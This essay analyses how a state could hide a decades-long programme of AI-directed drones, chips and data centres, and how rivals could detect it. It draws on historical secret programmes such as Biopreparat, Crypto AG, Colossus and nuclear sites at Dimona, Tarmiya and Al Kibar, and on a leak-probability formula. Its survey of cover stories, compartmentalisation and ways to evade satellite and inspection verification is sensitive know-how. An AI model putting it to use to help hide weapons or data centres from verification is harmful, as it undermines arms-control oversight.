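# How a State Could Hide a Decades-Long Programme of AI-Directed Hardware, and How Others Could Find It

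## What a secret programme of AI-directed hardware would involve

AI-directed hardware means machines whose actions AI software chooses, such as drones, vehicles, vessels and robots, as well as the chips and data centres used to train and run that software. A programme is secret if a government hides its existence or true purpose from other states. Governments have run secret programmes for nuclear weapons, stealth aircraft, spy satellites and codebreaking. A state that wanted a large force of AI-directed machines might spend twenty or thirty years recruiting staff and building, testing and storing the machines.

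Those rivals would use their own satellites and other remote sensors, which arms-control treaties call national technical means, to monitor the state without its cooperation. They would also have informants, customs records and company filings. All of these methods depend on signatures, which are observable traces of an activity, such as heat, power use, buildings, purchases or staff movements.

### What the work needs and what it leaves behind

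| Input | Likely signature | Ordinary activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Recruitment drives, job moves, patents | Commercial hiring |
| Chips | Sales and shipping records, purchases through middlemen | Commercial data centres, the second-hand trade |
| Electricity | Transmission lines, a constant heavy load, waste heat | Smelters, desalination plants, cryptocurrency mines |
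| Factories | Buildings, deliveries of motors, batteries and sensors | Civilian drone, car or machinery plants |
| Test ranges | Machines moving in the open, closed airspace or waters | Survey drones, routine military exercises |
| Software | Very little beyond the developers and their computers | Civilian robotics |
| Storage or deployment | Guarded warehouses, maintenance crews, units in training | Logistics depots, ordinary garrisons |

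Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. They suggest this is few enough for governments to check that none of them is working on a covert national project. They also expect such a project to leave a money trail when it buys raw materials, chips and data-centre components. The experts are only a small part of the workforce, though. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, which treats staff as the most likely source of leaks in any secret project.

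Analysts usually measure AI chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so that they can add up chips of different kinds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. According to the paper, outsiders can mostly find a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide it, while 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

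A large facility's electricity supply is hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) notes that even public satellite images show the transmission lines of plants with comparable demand. A state could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would also show up in satellite images.

These figures all concern computing. For factories, test ranges, software and storage, one can only reason from what the work involves. A drone plant is dual-use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military ends, and a delivery drone may differ from a weapon only by a payload bracket and some code. Developers can do much of their testing in simulation, but they eventually have to test a prototype outdoors, where a camera can record it. A finished machine that is switched off and stored indoors produces very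 little evidence. A state therefore probably leaves the most evidence while it is building and testing, and the least once it has a stockpile. A rival that doesn't detect the programme during the building and testing years may not get as good a chance later.

A large data centre is the easiest part of a secret programme to see, but the programme might not need its own. Software that steers a vehicle may need far less computing than a frontier model, and a state could also train it in a data centre that is already publicly known.

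### Hidden existence and hidden purpose

A government can hide that a programme exists, or it can leave the site in plain view and hide what it is for. Both count as undisclosed programmes, but investigators have to find the first kind, whereas with the second they have to work out the purpose of a site they can already see.

To find a programme whose existence is secret, an observer needs broad-area search, which means looking through imagery of a whole region for sites nobody has yet identified. If only the programme's purpose is secret, the observer already knows where the site is but needs to learn what happens inside, and more overhead imagery may not help. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that even after a commercial data centre is finished, outsiders often do not know for sure who is using its computing power.

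The methods of concealment differ as well. Intelligence services distinguish denial, which withholds true evidence from observers, from deception, which supplies false evidence. Hiding a programme's existence mostly requires denial. Hiding its purpose requires a cover story, the false ordinary purpose that a government gives for a site, an organisation or a purchase. A cover story may last better over several decades because nobody has to keep a large building out of sight, but it must keep fitting the facts as the site grows, the staff changes and the neighbours get curious.

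An undeclared site is a facility that a state had a duty to report under an international agreement but did not. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspect site at the request of another party to the agreement. It is useful against both kinds of secrecy, but only after somebody suspects a particular site.

Many weapons that people call secret belong to neither kind. One is the American B-21 bomber, which *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses. Its existence and purpose are public, while a special access programme, open only to a short list of people, protects most of the details. The article also describes a case much closer to hidden existence. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic-warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control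 of nuclear forces, and never hinted at it to Moscow.

### Why hide a capability instead of showing it

A state needs a reason to hide its forces, because forces that nobody knows about cannot deter enemies, reassure allies or impress neutral countries. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long take their title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life if anyone attacks, but tells no one about it.

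Green and Long's explanation is that some capabilities may stop working once a rival learns of them, because they exploit a weakness the rival can repair. A new tank, by contrast, still works after the enemy has read about it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets did make their submarines quieter, and the United States needed years to regain some of its advantage. Telling a rival about such an advantage without proof does little to help, since the rival has good reason to think it a bluff.

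*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) turns this into a prediction about long peacetime rivalries. States are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it, which makes losing one version bearable, and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. Most earlier scholarship, according to the paper's abstract, saw few incentives to signal at all. An example from Green and Long (2017) fits the prediction. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Airlines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were too sluggish to overhaul their communications quickly. CANOPY WING was the reverse case, because it was rare, valuable, and fairly easy for Moscow to defeat once it knew.

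On this test, the machines in AI-directed hardware resemble the tank, since a thousand armed drones still fly after a rival has counted them. The software may be closer to the submarine-tracking secret, because a rival that learned how it recognises a target or copes with jamming could build decoys and better jammers. That suggests a state would do best to show the drones and hide the code. James Holmes of the US Naval War College gives roughly this advice in his review of the article, saying that a state can reveal what a weapon does while concealing the technical data (Holmes 2020, *Article Review 145*). The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that the planes worked and fed them misleading information about how.

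Holmes's second objection is that a weapon its owners never practise with under realistic conditions is likely to disappoint them, and might not work at all. AI software seems especially prone to this, because its behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings is hard to predict from laboratory tests. Over a programme lasting decades, a state that wants to trust its hidden machines must occasionally test them outside, and each test is a chance for somebody to see them.

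Green and Long therefore give a strong reason to hide details and a weaker one to hide a whole force. The case for hiding the force depends more on delaying an adversary's response, an effect of concealment that Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure*. For example, a rival that learns of a drone force only after twenty years has lost twenty years it could have spent building one. Mahnken also sees uses for disclosure, such as provoking a competitor to spend heavily on defences against something it only partly understands.

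It has also lost the chance to stop the build-up by force. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) analyse preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. They argue that most large and rapid shifts of power result from a state's own decision to invest in arms. If the investment is perfectly visible, peace holds because the rival's threat to attack deters the state from arming. If the state can hide the investment, it may try to finish arming before the rival attacks and present the result as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

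A toy calculation shows how much turns on the chance of detection. Let *p* be the probability that the rival notices in time, *G* the gain from finishing the force, and *L* the loss from a preventive attack. Leaving aside the cost of the weapons, arming pays when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

A secret programme is never worthwhile if it is certain to be discovered (*p* = 1). If the loss from discovery would be four times the gain from staying secret, the programme is worthwhile as long as *p*, the chance of discovery, is below one in five. Over a long programme, *p* rises each year. The detection hazard is the chance that a programme still secret at the start of a year is discovered during that year.

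The theory concerns rapid shifts, but it can also apply to a thirty-year build-up that stays hidden, because the rival's estimate changes all at once when it finds out. Rivals can also suspect a hidden programme before they have proof. The Washington Times (2025) quoted a member of the US-China Commission, which advises Congress, as saying of Chinese AI, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." The remark describes an attitude and is not evidence that a hidden programme exists.

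### Would anyone notice?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether governments would notice a project that might produce a machine far more intelligent than people. This was an early version of the question, though it did not concern drones. *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, by the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023), reproduces the passage. Bostrom thought that intelligence agencies were not looking very hard at the time, but would probably start once prestigious scientists believed superintelligence was close. He thought it would be fairly easy to follow only the leading project, but much harder to stop all such work, because small groups and individuals could make some progress. Projects that needed a lot of physical capital would be easier to monitor, but AI research, he wrote, "requires only a personal computer".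 He expected that agencies could still identify most of the capable people with a long-standing interest in the field.

Carrigan objects that this is politically naive, particularly because it assumes that technology firms are not already closely tied to the national security state. The larger change since 2014 is in the hardware, which has moved frontier AI into Bostrom's easier category. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, on a 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, needs about as much electricity as Seattle and had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. Epoch AI concludes that the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project is "somewhat inapt", since a project on this scale is much harder to hide from the rest of the world.

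Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to lower the computing power that a given capability requires, and better chips to fit that power into smaller buildings. If they are right, last decade's worry that a personal computer might be enough could return in a milder form, and a programme that runs for decades would have time to benefit from these improvements. It is also unclear whether agencies can adequately monitor even today's AI computing. IFP, an American think tank, still recommends that they develop their own means of doing so.

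A recent Chinese case gives some idea of how much can stay hidden, and for how long. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine. These machines print the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially. The project was kept secret even though China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips was public and about six years old. Former ASML engineers worked on the machine under false names, with orders that nobody outside should know what they were building or even that they were there.

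The wider effort left many traces. Recruiters from the electronics company Huawei had been approaching ASML staff since at least 2020. A team under a former ASML head of light-source technology filed eight patents in 18 months, and one research institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. These traces showed that China was pursuing the technology and had most of what it needed, but the prototype itself came to light only through people with knowledge of the project. In April 2025, after the prototype was finished, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology. He may still prove right about usable machines, since the prototype had not yet made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The account rests on anonymous sources, and what intelligence services knew beforehand is not public.

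That secret covers a few years and one link in the supply chain. Nobody can study a programme that is still hidden after decades, so the evidence on whether one could stay secret that long must be indirect. It comes from older secret programmes, mostly for other weapons, and from measurements of today's hardware.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a state secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate assumes a deal under which both countries open their records and admit auditors, which would provide much more information than spying alone. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the forecasters say that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and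 that they remain substantially uncertain.

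## How states keep thousands of people silent

A secret programme that lasts for decades has to keep hiring, and each new employee may boast, fall out with a manager or emigrate. Even so, governments have kept workforces of tens of thousands quiet for more than a decade. They tell most employees little about the work, and make it difficult and dangerous to pass on what they do know.

### Methods of control

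The most important method is to divide the knowledge. Employees in a compartmented programme learn only what their own job requires and need separate permission for anything else. A technician can build a pump without knowing what will flow through it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Soviet Union classified its biological weapons programme even higher than its nuclear one, because an international treaty was about to make the biological programme illegal. Access required a special "F clearance", which very few officers or officials held at the start. Managers at Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm, ranked too low to learn how the leadership made its decisions.

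Compartmentalisation rarely prevents every leak. Biopreparat's scientists learned about the military side from army colleagues who let things slip at work or over a drink. Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg later reconstructed part of the programme's history from those scientists' memories.

Security officers vet applicants to a compartment by looking into their relatives, debts, politics and foreign contacts, and they repeat the checks later. The Soviet authorities also tried to convince employees that the work was necessary, since people who believe this have less reason to expose it. The former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed all had to attend KGB briefings, where they were told, falsely, that the United States was still developing biological weapons, and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some of the scientists found the briefings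 a crude appeal to patriotism.

A government can also move the work somewhere remote. The Soviet Union built closed cities for its nuclear weapons, left them off public maps and let nobody in without a pass. It isolated its early biological work on a smaller scale. In 1933 the secret police opened a laboratory in a former monastery in Suzdal, where the staff lived in the monks' cells and needed special permission to leave the grounds. Isolation limits whom employees can talk to, but a town left off the map is still visible in satellite photographs.

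A cover employer lets people on a secret programme live in ordinary cities and gives them something to say about their jobs. Biopreparat was officially a state pharmaceutical agency, but its main work was weapons, as its former deputy head Alibek recalls in *Biohazard*. By 1988 it also controlled Soviet production of vaccines and antibiotics, so an employee who told neighbours that he made medicines might have been telling the truth.

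The law deters those who still want to talk. In Britain the Official Secrets Act applies to staff long after they retire, and Soviet law treated fleeing abroad as treason, punishable by death. Governments also restrict foreign travel, especially with family, and censor what scientists publish. But censorship can itself reveal a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A state that withdrew its best robotics researchers from conferences today would run the same risk.

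Secrecy makes the work worse. The Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015) reviews a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists from both superpowers. Many Soviet institutes could not pass on practical know-how, even internally, mainly because their leaders put secrecy first. Some scientists faked results to escape punishment for slow progress. The American programme, which ended in 1969, let its scientists talk to colleagues elsewhere and shared knowledge better. A programme of AI-directed hardware would probably suffer in the same way as the Soviet one, since the people who write a drone's software need to hear about crashes from those who test it.

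### Three secrets that lasted

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The leadership created Biopreparat in 1974. The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), Alibek says that Biopreparat had about 32,000 staff when he helped run it, and that more than 60,000 people took part in the whole programme "to varying degrees".

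An accident nearly gave it away in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The CIA brought in the biologist Matthew Meselson to help assess possible explanations, and his investigations went on for more than a decade. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* dates confirmation of the leak to 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

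Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, revealed much more after defecting to Britain during a trip to Paris in 1989. Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but Leitenberg dates it to October, as does *The Elephant in the Room* (2014) by Davis, who helped debrief Pasechnik. Alibek left for the United States in 1992. The programme's full size became known only through these defections, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

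Crypto AG kept a much smaller secret for much longer. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to governments. On 12 June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, each secretly bought half of it, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. They used their control to rig the machines so that they could read the customers' messages. The CIA became the sole owner in 1994. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring's *Operation Rubicon* explains that the two services bought the firm through intermediaries, so even its employees did not know who owned it. The payroll grew to more than 250 people in the 1970s, according to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century*, a reprint of the Washington Post's investigation, and nearly all of them could describe their jobs honestly without giving anything away.

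Peter Frutiger, an engineer at Crypto, worked it out anyway. He had travelled to Damascus to deal with Syrian complaints about the machines, and had apparently fixed their weaknesses without asking headquarters. In 1977 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages, and Crypto's chief executive fired him. According to the CIA's internal history, quoted by The News International, Frutiger "had figured out the Minerva secret and it was not safe with him" (Minerva was the company's code name). The CIA was furious about the dismissal because it would rather have kept him quiet on the payroll.

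In 1992 Iran arrested one of the firm's best salesmen, Hans Bühler, for espionage, the German broadcaster DW reports. He had nothing to confess because he did not know who owned the company. He died in 2018 without learning the full story, according to Crypto Museum's *The Hans Bühler Affair*. The operation also ended in 2018, and German, American and Swiss journalists made it public in February 2020.

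Of the three examples, Britain's Colossus computers are the closest to hidden AI hardware, since the secret was a set of computing machines. Engineers under Tommy Flowers at the Post Office's research station built them to help break the teleprinter cipher of the German high command. The first Colossus began operating in early 1944 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and ten were running by the end of the war. Bletchley then employed about 9,000 people, some 300 of them in the section that used the machines. After the war the government had most of the machines dismantled, and Flowers burned his drawings. Two remained in secret use until about 1960. Nobody defected to reveal them. The government itself released photographs in 1975, a year after a retired intelligence officer published a book on the codebreaking. Until then, historians usually credited the American ENIAC as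 the first large electronic computer.

### A formula for leaks

The best-known attempt to calculate how long a group can keep a secret comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to test theories such as a faked moon landing. Let *N* be the number of people who share the secret and *p* the chance that any one of them gives it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody does so in that year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes uses this as the average number of fatal leaks per year. If leaks are rare and independent of each other, the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is

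L(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

He estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had at least an even chance of becoming public within the time it actually took.

| Scandal | People counted | Years to exposure | *p*, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
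| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest value of *p*, about 4 in a million, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. For 30,000 people, (1 − *p*)^*N* is about 0.885, which gives 0.115 expected leaks per year. Over 20 years that is 2.31 expected leaks, so the chance of exposure is 1 − exp(−2.31), or about 90%. The chance stays below 5% for 20 years only if no more than 628 people know, and for 50 years only if no more than 251 do.

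The same value of *p* gives these results for the three secrets above:

| Secret | People counted | Period | Calculated chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 32,000 | 1974–1989 | 85% |
| Colossus, everyone at Bletchley | 9,000 | 1944–1975 | 67% |
| Colossus, only the section using it | 300 | 1944–1975 | 4% |
| Crypto AG, whole payroll | 250 | 1970–2020 | 5% |

The formula's apparent fit with Biopreparat comes mostly from a single American case. The formula makes exposure by 1989 likely, and a defector did expose Biopreparat that year. But Grimes chose *p* so that an agency of 30,000 people would have an even chance of exposure within six years, because the NSA was exposed within that time. Any other organisation of that size gets the same six-year half-life, and 20 years is a little over three half-lives. The calculation therefore assumes that Soviet weapons scientists, who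 could face execution, leak as readily as American intelligence staff.

The result also depends on who is counted as part of the programme. With Alibek's figure of 60,000 people and a start date of 1972, when the convention was signed, the formula gives about a 2% chance of reaching October 1989 without a fatal leak. Soviet controls may have worked better than the formula assumes. The headcount may also be too high, since it dates from the programme's last years and includes people who knew very little.

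### Who counts as knowing

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes estimated *p* only from secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, but including them would lower *p*. Grimes accepts that this bias may exist but argues that his other choices more than offset it, particularly counting an agency's entire staff as conspirators.

Hagen points out that this choice also causes a problem, because an institution's size is a poor guide to how many of its people could have discovered the secret. Suppose only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees understood what PRISM did. Then *p* for people who know is about 100 times higher, and the limit for 20 years falls from 628 people to six. Overcounting does little harm if it is consistent, so comparing all of Biopreparat with all of the NSA is reasonable. But applying a *p* based on whole agencies to a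 small inner circle, as in the 4% figure for Colossus, is misleading.

The formula also treats every member as equally likely to leak. The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen cites, notes that none of the three people who exposed the scandals Grimes studied was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, reported fraud at the FBI laboratory that he had taken no part in. Hagen replies that they were at least insiders, who are better placed than outsiders to notice such things. By Zilinskas's account, what is known about the Soviet programme comes from people in its civilian branch, while the officers and officials who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny it. Pasechnik ran an institute and Alibek was second in command of all Biopreparat. A secret's survival probably depends more on a few senior people who can travel than on thousands of technicians who can't.

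In practice, the chance of a leak in a given year also depends on politics. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which restates the model, however, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that past silence has no effect on that chance. Pasechnik defected as the Soviet Union was weakening, and Alibek after it had collapsed. A programme planned for thirty years has to stay secret through whatever happens to the state in that time.

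A constant *N* also leaves out former employees. If 500 people work on a programme and a tenth of them leave and are replaced each year, after 30 years 1,500 former employees know something, three times as many as the current staff. Grimes's first treatment of changing numbers suggested that the chance of exposure could fall as conspirators died. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) adds up the risk year by year, so the total can only rise, but it leaves the result for a constant staff unchanged.

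Crypto AG shows another gap, because people can discover a secret without being told. The formula gives the company's secret a 95% chance of lasting fifty years, but Frutiger worked it out after seven from evidence inside the machines he was repairing. An engineer on a supposedly civilian drone could make a similar discovery by finding a function for choosing targets in its software. Grimes's figures also leave out anything outsiders might find, so they cover only part of the yearly detection hazard.

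### Who hears the leak

A foreign intelligence service can learn a secret long before the public does. Pasechnik's information went to the British and American governments, which raised it privately with Moscow in March 1990. Leitenberg counts up to fifteen more occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior British and American figures pressed the Soviet leadership to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied it existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it. His successor in the Kremlin, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it publicly only in 1992, under American pressure.

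The gap was much longer for Crypto AG, an operation that Swiss intelligence knew about by 1993 at the latest and let continue until 2018. Moscow learned of Britain's wartime codebreaking even earlier in that programme's life. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, passed on decrypted German messages before the first Colossus was running. The British public learned of the codebreaking only three decades later.

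A private leak about a hidden drone force is enough to let rival states prepare defences. They have good reason to say nothing publicly, since an announcement might endanger the source. The state hiding the force therefore cannot conclude from public silence that its secret is safe.

Hagen argues, however, that confessions and leaks often fail to turn a suspicion into an accepted fact, because outsiders struggle to tell the true ones from the false. In 2014 the NSA released papers showing that it once had some kind of gentleman's agreement with Crypto AG, according to Crypto Museum, but the operation continued for another four years.

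A leak may also expose only the leaker's own compartment. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Ministry of Defence ran the larger and more important part of the Soviet programme, and that part remains unknown to outsiders, at least in the open literature. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, nearly 25 years after Pasechnik's defection, the ministry's three main biological laboratories were still closed to foreigners.

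### Replacing people with AI

A state could make leaks less likely by employing fewer people. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of hundreds to thousands of experts gives a rough idea of the numbers involved. At Grimes's preferred value of *p*, a secret shared by 5,000 people has a 33% chance of coming out within 20 years, and one shared by 500 people has a 4% chance. If AI agents wrote the code, ran the simulations and analysed the test flights, a state might be able to reduce the number of people who share the secret from 5,000 towards 500.

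The benefit is uncertain because *p* is uncertain. With the value of *p* from the FBI case, those 500 people have a 90% chance of exposure, and even 50 people have a 22% chance. A small expert team may well be closer to the FBI case than to the NSA case, since most of its members would understand what they were building.

Some experts are also hard to replace. The secret Chinese lithography project relied on former ASML engineers, who had rare experience with the real machines. A drone force needs builders, factory workers, range crews and mechanics too. They would know less than the engineers, so a cover story could satisfy more of them. Robots might eventually do some of their work, but people would have to build and test the robots first.

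Automation could also weaken the compartments. If 200 engineers each write one part of a drone's software, each can reveal only that part. An AI system that writes and tests all the software needs access to all of it, and so do the people who maintain the system. Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM, was a contractor whose work on the NSA's computers let him copy documents about many programmes besides his own. AI could also help security officers monitor the remaining staff, for example by flagging unusual downloads. That would lower *p*, but it is unclear whether it would make up for the wider access. An automated programme would have fewer people to keep silent, but some of them could reveal nearly everything. This is one reason why proposals for AI agreements include protection for whistleblowers.

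## How secret work is disguised as ordinary industry

Even when workers keep quiet, outsiders can see factories and power lines and trace foreign machinery, so a state that cannot hide these things has to explain them. It can lie about what a visible plant is for, run a secret line inside a real civilian plant, keep a secret programme beside a declared one, or put the work underground. Most states with secret programmes have combined these methods. Biopreparat, for instance, made real vaccines as well as weapons.

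The best-documented cases concern nuclear weapons. A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant then extracts it. Highly enriched uranium contains far more uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Making either material requires unusual buildings and equipment. Each date range below ends at the first documented discovery, though some foreign intelligence services may have known earlier.

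| Site | What the state hid | Cover story | How long it held | What broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, Israel | A reactor | Textile plant, among others | About two years, to 1960 | A businessman's tip, then photographs |
| Dimona, underground | A reprocessing plant | Research and training centre | Through eight American visits, 1961–1969 | Informants, later a technician |
| Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, Iraq | Uranium enrichment | Declared research, transformer factory | 1982–1991 | Defeat in war, a defector, inspections |
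| Several sites, Brazil | Military nuclear research | The declared civilian programme | 1979 to the mid-1980s | The end of military rule |
| Al Kibar, Syria | A reactor | An ordinary military building | About 2001–2007 | Photographs from inside |
| Natanz, Iran | An enrichment plant | A project against desertification | About two years, to 2002 | An exiled opposition group |
| Fordow, Iran | An enrichment plant | A military base | About three years, to 2009 | Western intelligence |
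| Yongbyon, North Korea | An enrichment plant | A fuel-rod factory | 2009–2010 | North Korea's own decision |

Few of these disguises lasted even ten years. But the table can only include disguises that failed, so nobody can tell from it how many others have worked.

### A false purpose for a visible plant

Israel built the Dimona reactor in the Negev desert under a secret 1957 agreement with France. Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, published the American documents on how Washington found out. In September 1960 the American ambassador was flying near the site in a helicopter when somebody on board asked what the large construction project was. Addy Cohen, the Israeli Treasury official hosting the trip, replied that it was a textile plant. He later recalled making this up on the spot, with a real textile plant at Dimona in mind.

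Other officials variously told Americans that the site was a metallurgical research centre, a weather installation, or part of a new university. The head of the development ministry called it a military installation and suggested asking the military attaché. Anyone who compared these answers would have known that most of them were false.

The textile story also did not match the building. Photographs that British and American attachés took in late 1960 clearly show a reactor dome. Earlier that year, in the summer, an employee of the American company that had installed Israel's small research reactor at Soreq told the American embassy that French staff were building a much larger reactor near Beersheba. He had heard this from an Israeli oil executive. In December an American intelligence estimate concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the site.

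Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion then told parliament that Dimona was a research reactor for peaceful purposes. This was a much better cover story because Israel could admit to anything a camera could record, including the reactor, the French engineers and the uranium, and lie only about its plans for the plutonium. The story held up through nearly a decade of visits by American scientists, compared with three months for the textile story.

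At Tarmiya, a plant north of Baghdad, Iraq made a mistake like the one in the textile story. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Iraq said that Tarmiya made transformers. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the first team noticed that the site had needed a huge supply of electricity and held many identical distribution cabinets, neither of which suited a transformer factory.

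*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Jay Davis and David Kay, who both took part in the inspections, describes a 175-megawatt substation that fed two buildings full of transformers, one on each side of a hall measuring 80 by 120 metres. The hall was for electromagnetic isotope separation, in which machines called calutrons fire a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so a collector can catch it separately. Eight of the planned 70 machines were running when the war began. At full design output, the plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year.

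Syria disguised the shape of its building as well as its purpose. The reactor at Al Kibar, in a desert valley near the Euphrates, closely resembled one at Yongbyon in North Korea. American intelligence officials said in April 2008 that Syria had added outer walls and a false roof to hide the resemblance, and had buried the cooling pipes. From above, the building looked like a plain square block. Israel obtained photographs of the inside, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer, and bombed the building in September 2007. Syria cleared the wreckage and said the building had been an ordinary military site. IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium there in 2008, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

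### Secret work inside or beside declared work

Iraq's other main site, the Tuwaitha research centre, needed no false purpose. Iraq had declared it to the IAEA, whose inspectors came twice a year. Thorne, a former IAEA inspector, writes that the inspected facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. The agency's job was to account for the nuclear material Iraq had declared, and it didn't search the other buildings. It could have called for a special inspection but had never used that power anywhere.

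From 1982 Iraq developed several generations of calutrons at Tuwaitha. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, Iraq later declared that it had produced 640 grams of uranium there, enriched to an average of 7.2%. This was well below weapons grade, but Iraq had produced it at a site that international inspectors visited regularly.

Iraq also did secret work inside a reactor that inspectors were checking. Davis and Kay report that technicians put uranium into a fuel bundle intended only for display, ran it through the Soviet-built reactor and extracted about three grams of plutonium. They obtained another three grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from its checks. These quantities are tiny, but they show that an inspected machine can do undeclared work between visits.

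Iraq used its ordinary industry to make equipment and materials for its nuclear effort. The American non-profit NTI counts more than 20 factories and state industrial establishments that took part. Parts made at many sites are harder to connect with a weapon than parts from a single plant. But spreading the work also means that more managers handle suspicious orders.

A declared programme can also make stray evidence of a secret one look innocent. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told an American diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor. Cohen and Burr report that American intelligence took this to mean the small reactor at Soreq, which the United States was helping to build. The remark may well have referred to the secret reactor at Dimona.

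Brazil ran two nuclear programmes at once. The official one rested on a 1975 agreement with West Germany and was open to international inspection. In 1979 the military government set up a parallel one that inspectors had no right to see. The navy worked on centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, to make submarine fuel. The army studied graphite and plutonium, and the air force tried enrichment with lasers. Some of the research concerned weapons, although most officers seem to have wanted only the option of building a weapon. Brazil had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the parallel programme did not violate it.

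Brazil's official nuclear programme gave it a public reason to train nuclear engineers and handle uranium. The end of military rule in 1985 exposed a secret parallel programme that foreign inspectors had no authority to look for. In 1986, the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* reported on deep shafts at an air force site in Serra do Cachimbo. President Fernando Collor ceremonially closed that test site in 1990.

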